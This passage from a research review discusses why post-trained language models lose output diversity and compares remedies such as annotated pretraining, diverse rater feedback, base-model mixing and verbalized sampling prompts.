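One printed example also shows that a model can satisfy a distance measure and still keep some of its habits. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model, answering in six roles, named six different books, but these included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Four of the six answers also used the same layout, with the title first and then a labelled section on why the book is popular.

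### Preserving the choices learned in pretraining

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* starts earlier, by changing pretraining. One language model labels each passage of the pretraining text with short tags for features such as topic, location and characters, and a new model learns to write the tags before the passage. The example answers in SFT have tags too, but the loss excludes the tags, so training shouldn't narrow the model's choice of them. When someone later asks for a story, the model writes tags such as "Baghdad" and then a story that fits them.

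In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, combining annotated pretraining with tags written before each answer closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and an ordinary SFT model. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost unchanged, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%. Removing either the annotated pretraining or the tags eliminated most of the gain in diversity.

A developer therefore can't apply the method to an existing model without repeating the pretraining. The largest model trained with the method had 2.5 billion parameters. Its training stopped after SFT, so later preference tuning might still narrow the choice of tags. The tags also describe content more than form. Tags for tone or layout might preserve a choice of registers in the same way, but the experiments didn't test this.

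### Changing how people rate answers

Collecting ratings from a wider range of people, as PRISM did, can change which style dominates without producing a mixture of styles. The standard objective nearly eliminates a style that only 20% of raters prefer, whoever those raters are. To get a mixture, a developer would also need an objective like Slocum and colleagues', or separate reward models for groups with different tastes.

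Even then, the developer would have to distinguish differences in taste from random disagreement. Raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset. Slocum and colleagues, who used this dataset in one of their experiments, note that much of the disagreement is probably random. Asking the same raters twice would help to identify stable preferences.

Raters could also judge sets of answers. In an ordinary comparison, the rater sees one joke from each side and can't know that the model tells the same joke every time. A rater who saw five from each side would notice the repetition. People can judge variety fairly consistently for some kinds of text. When Zhang and colleagues' annotators rated how different two answers were, their agreement was 0.87 for stories and 0.86 for jokes, but only 0.54 for poems.

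Those judgements were used to evaluate finished models, not to train them. Lanchantin and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Padmakumar and colleagues for collecting human preferences in a way that encourages diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a version of DivPO in which a language model picked the most and least diverse answers from the whole group. This increased the number of different words by only 2% over the starting model, compared with 35% when DivPO used low probability to measure rarity. An AI judge may therefore be a poor substitute for people in judging diversity, at least with that prompt.

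A third option is to let users choose. Wang and colleagues suggest a slider that would adjust the base model's control, and the numbered roles in *Forty Shades of Blue* already let a user switch between one standard answer and a varied set. Neither lets the user pick a particular style, such as plain prose with honest hedges. Users can ask for a style in words, but preference tuning can make a model less responsive to such instructions, as Dierking and colleagues found for questions of values. A little extra training fixed this and largely preserved the model's default, so developers could probably keep a popular default and still offer other styles.

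### Different words, same story

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, challenges the way researchers measure success. Most studies count words or compare embeddings. This paper examines two patterns in creative writing, a story's emotional arc and its type of opening, and finds that both collapse even under training methods meant to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that the reward implicitly favors certain patterns, which the model learns to exploit and training then amplifies.

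Several results above fit this objection. GX-Chen and colleagues' method increased the variety of wording in chat answers without raising embedding diversity. Slocum and colleagues print two stories from DPO and two from their own method. The doctor is called Amelia in both DPO stories and has a new name in each of the other two, but all four stories are about an ailing relative and a devoted or tearful doctor. Four stories are weak evidence, but they show how the number of different names could rise while the plot and mood stay much the same.

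Mixing in a base model may do better. Wang and colleagues found that this gave long stories substantially more varied turning points and rises and falls in emotional intensity than the tuned model did, at comparable quality. This only partly answers the objection, because they measured quality by how predictable the text was to the tuned model and didn't classify openings. The workshop paper is also about training methods, whereas the base model never went through the training that caused the collapse.

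*Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes existing measures for not specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. It proposes tracking themes, emotional movement and style through each stage of training. By the same reasoning, a remedy for uniformly confident, orderly answers should be tested on hedges and layout as well as on names and topics.

### Can prompting repair what training removed?

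Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine the loss of diversity and that changes at inference time, when the finished model is in use, alone can't fix it. Zhang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this, because their prompt recovers two-thirds of the base model's diversity without further training.

Karouzos and colleagues made reasoning models answer without writing out their reasoning, but still asked for one answer at a time. The answers to most tasks stayed just as similar. Zhang and colleagues changed the request and found that a tuned model can still produce many alternatives that it almost never gives in reply to an ordinary prompt. So post-training seems to hide much of the range without erasing it.

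Prompting may not recover all of the lost range. In the poem test, a third of the diversity was still missing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* compared ordinary prompts with having the model brainstorm ideas first and with asking for several different stories in the same context. Asking for several stories helped more than brainstorming, but neither brought tuned Qwen and Llama models back to the level of their base versions. The success of base-aligned collaboration doesn't show that prompting is enough, because that method adds a second model that still has the lost range.

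A larger model can gain more variety from a better prompt and still write less varied stories than a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues measured improvement over a direct request and found that verbalized sampling increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* measured the level of diversity reached and found that larger tuned models generally wrote less varied stories, even with prompts designed to encourage variety. Larger models may gain more because their ordinary answers were more alike to begin with.
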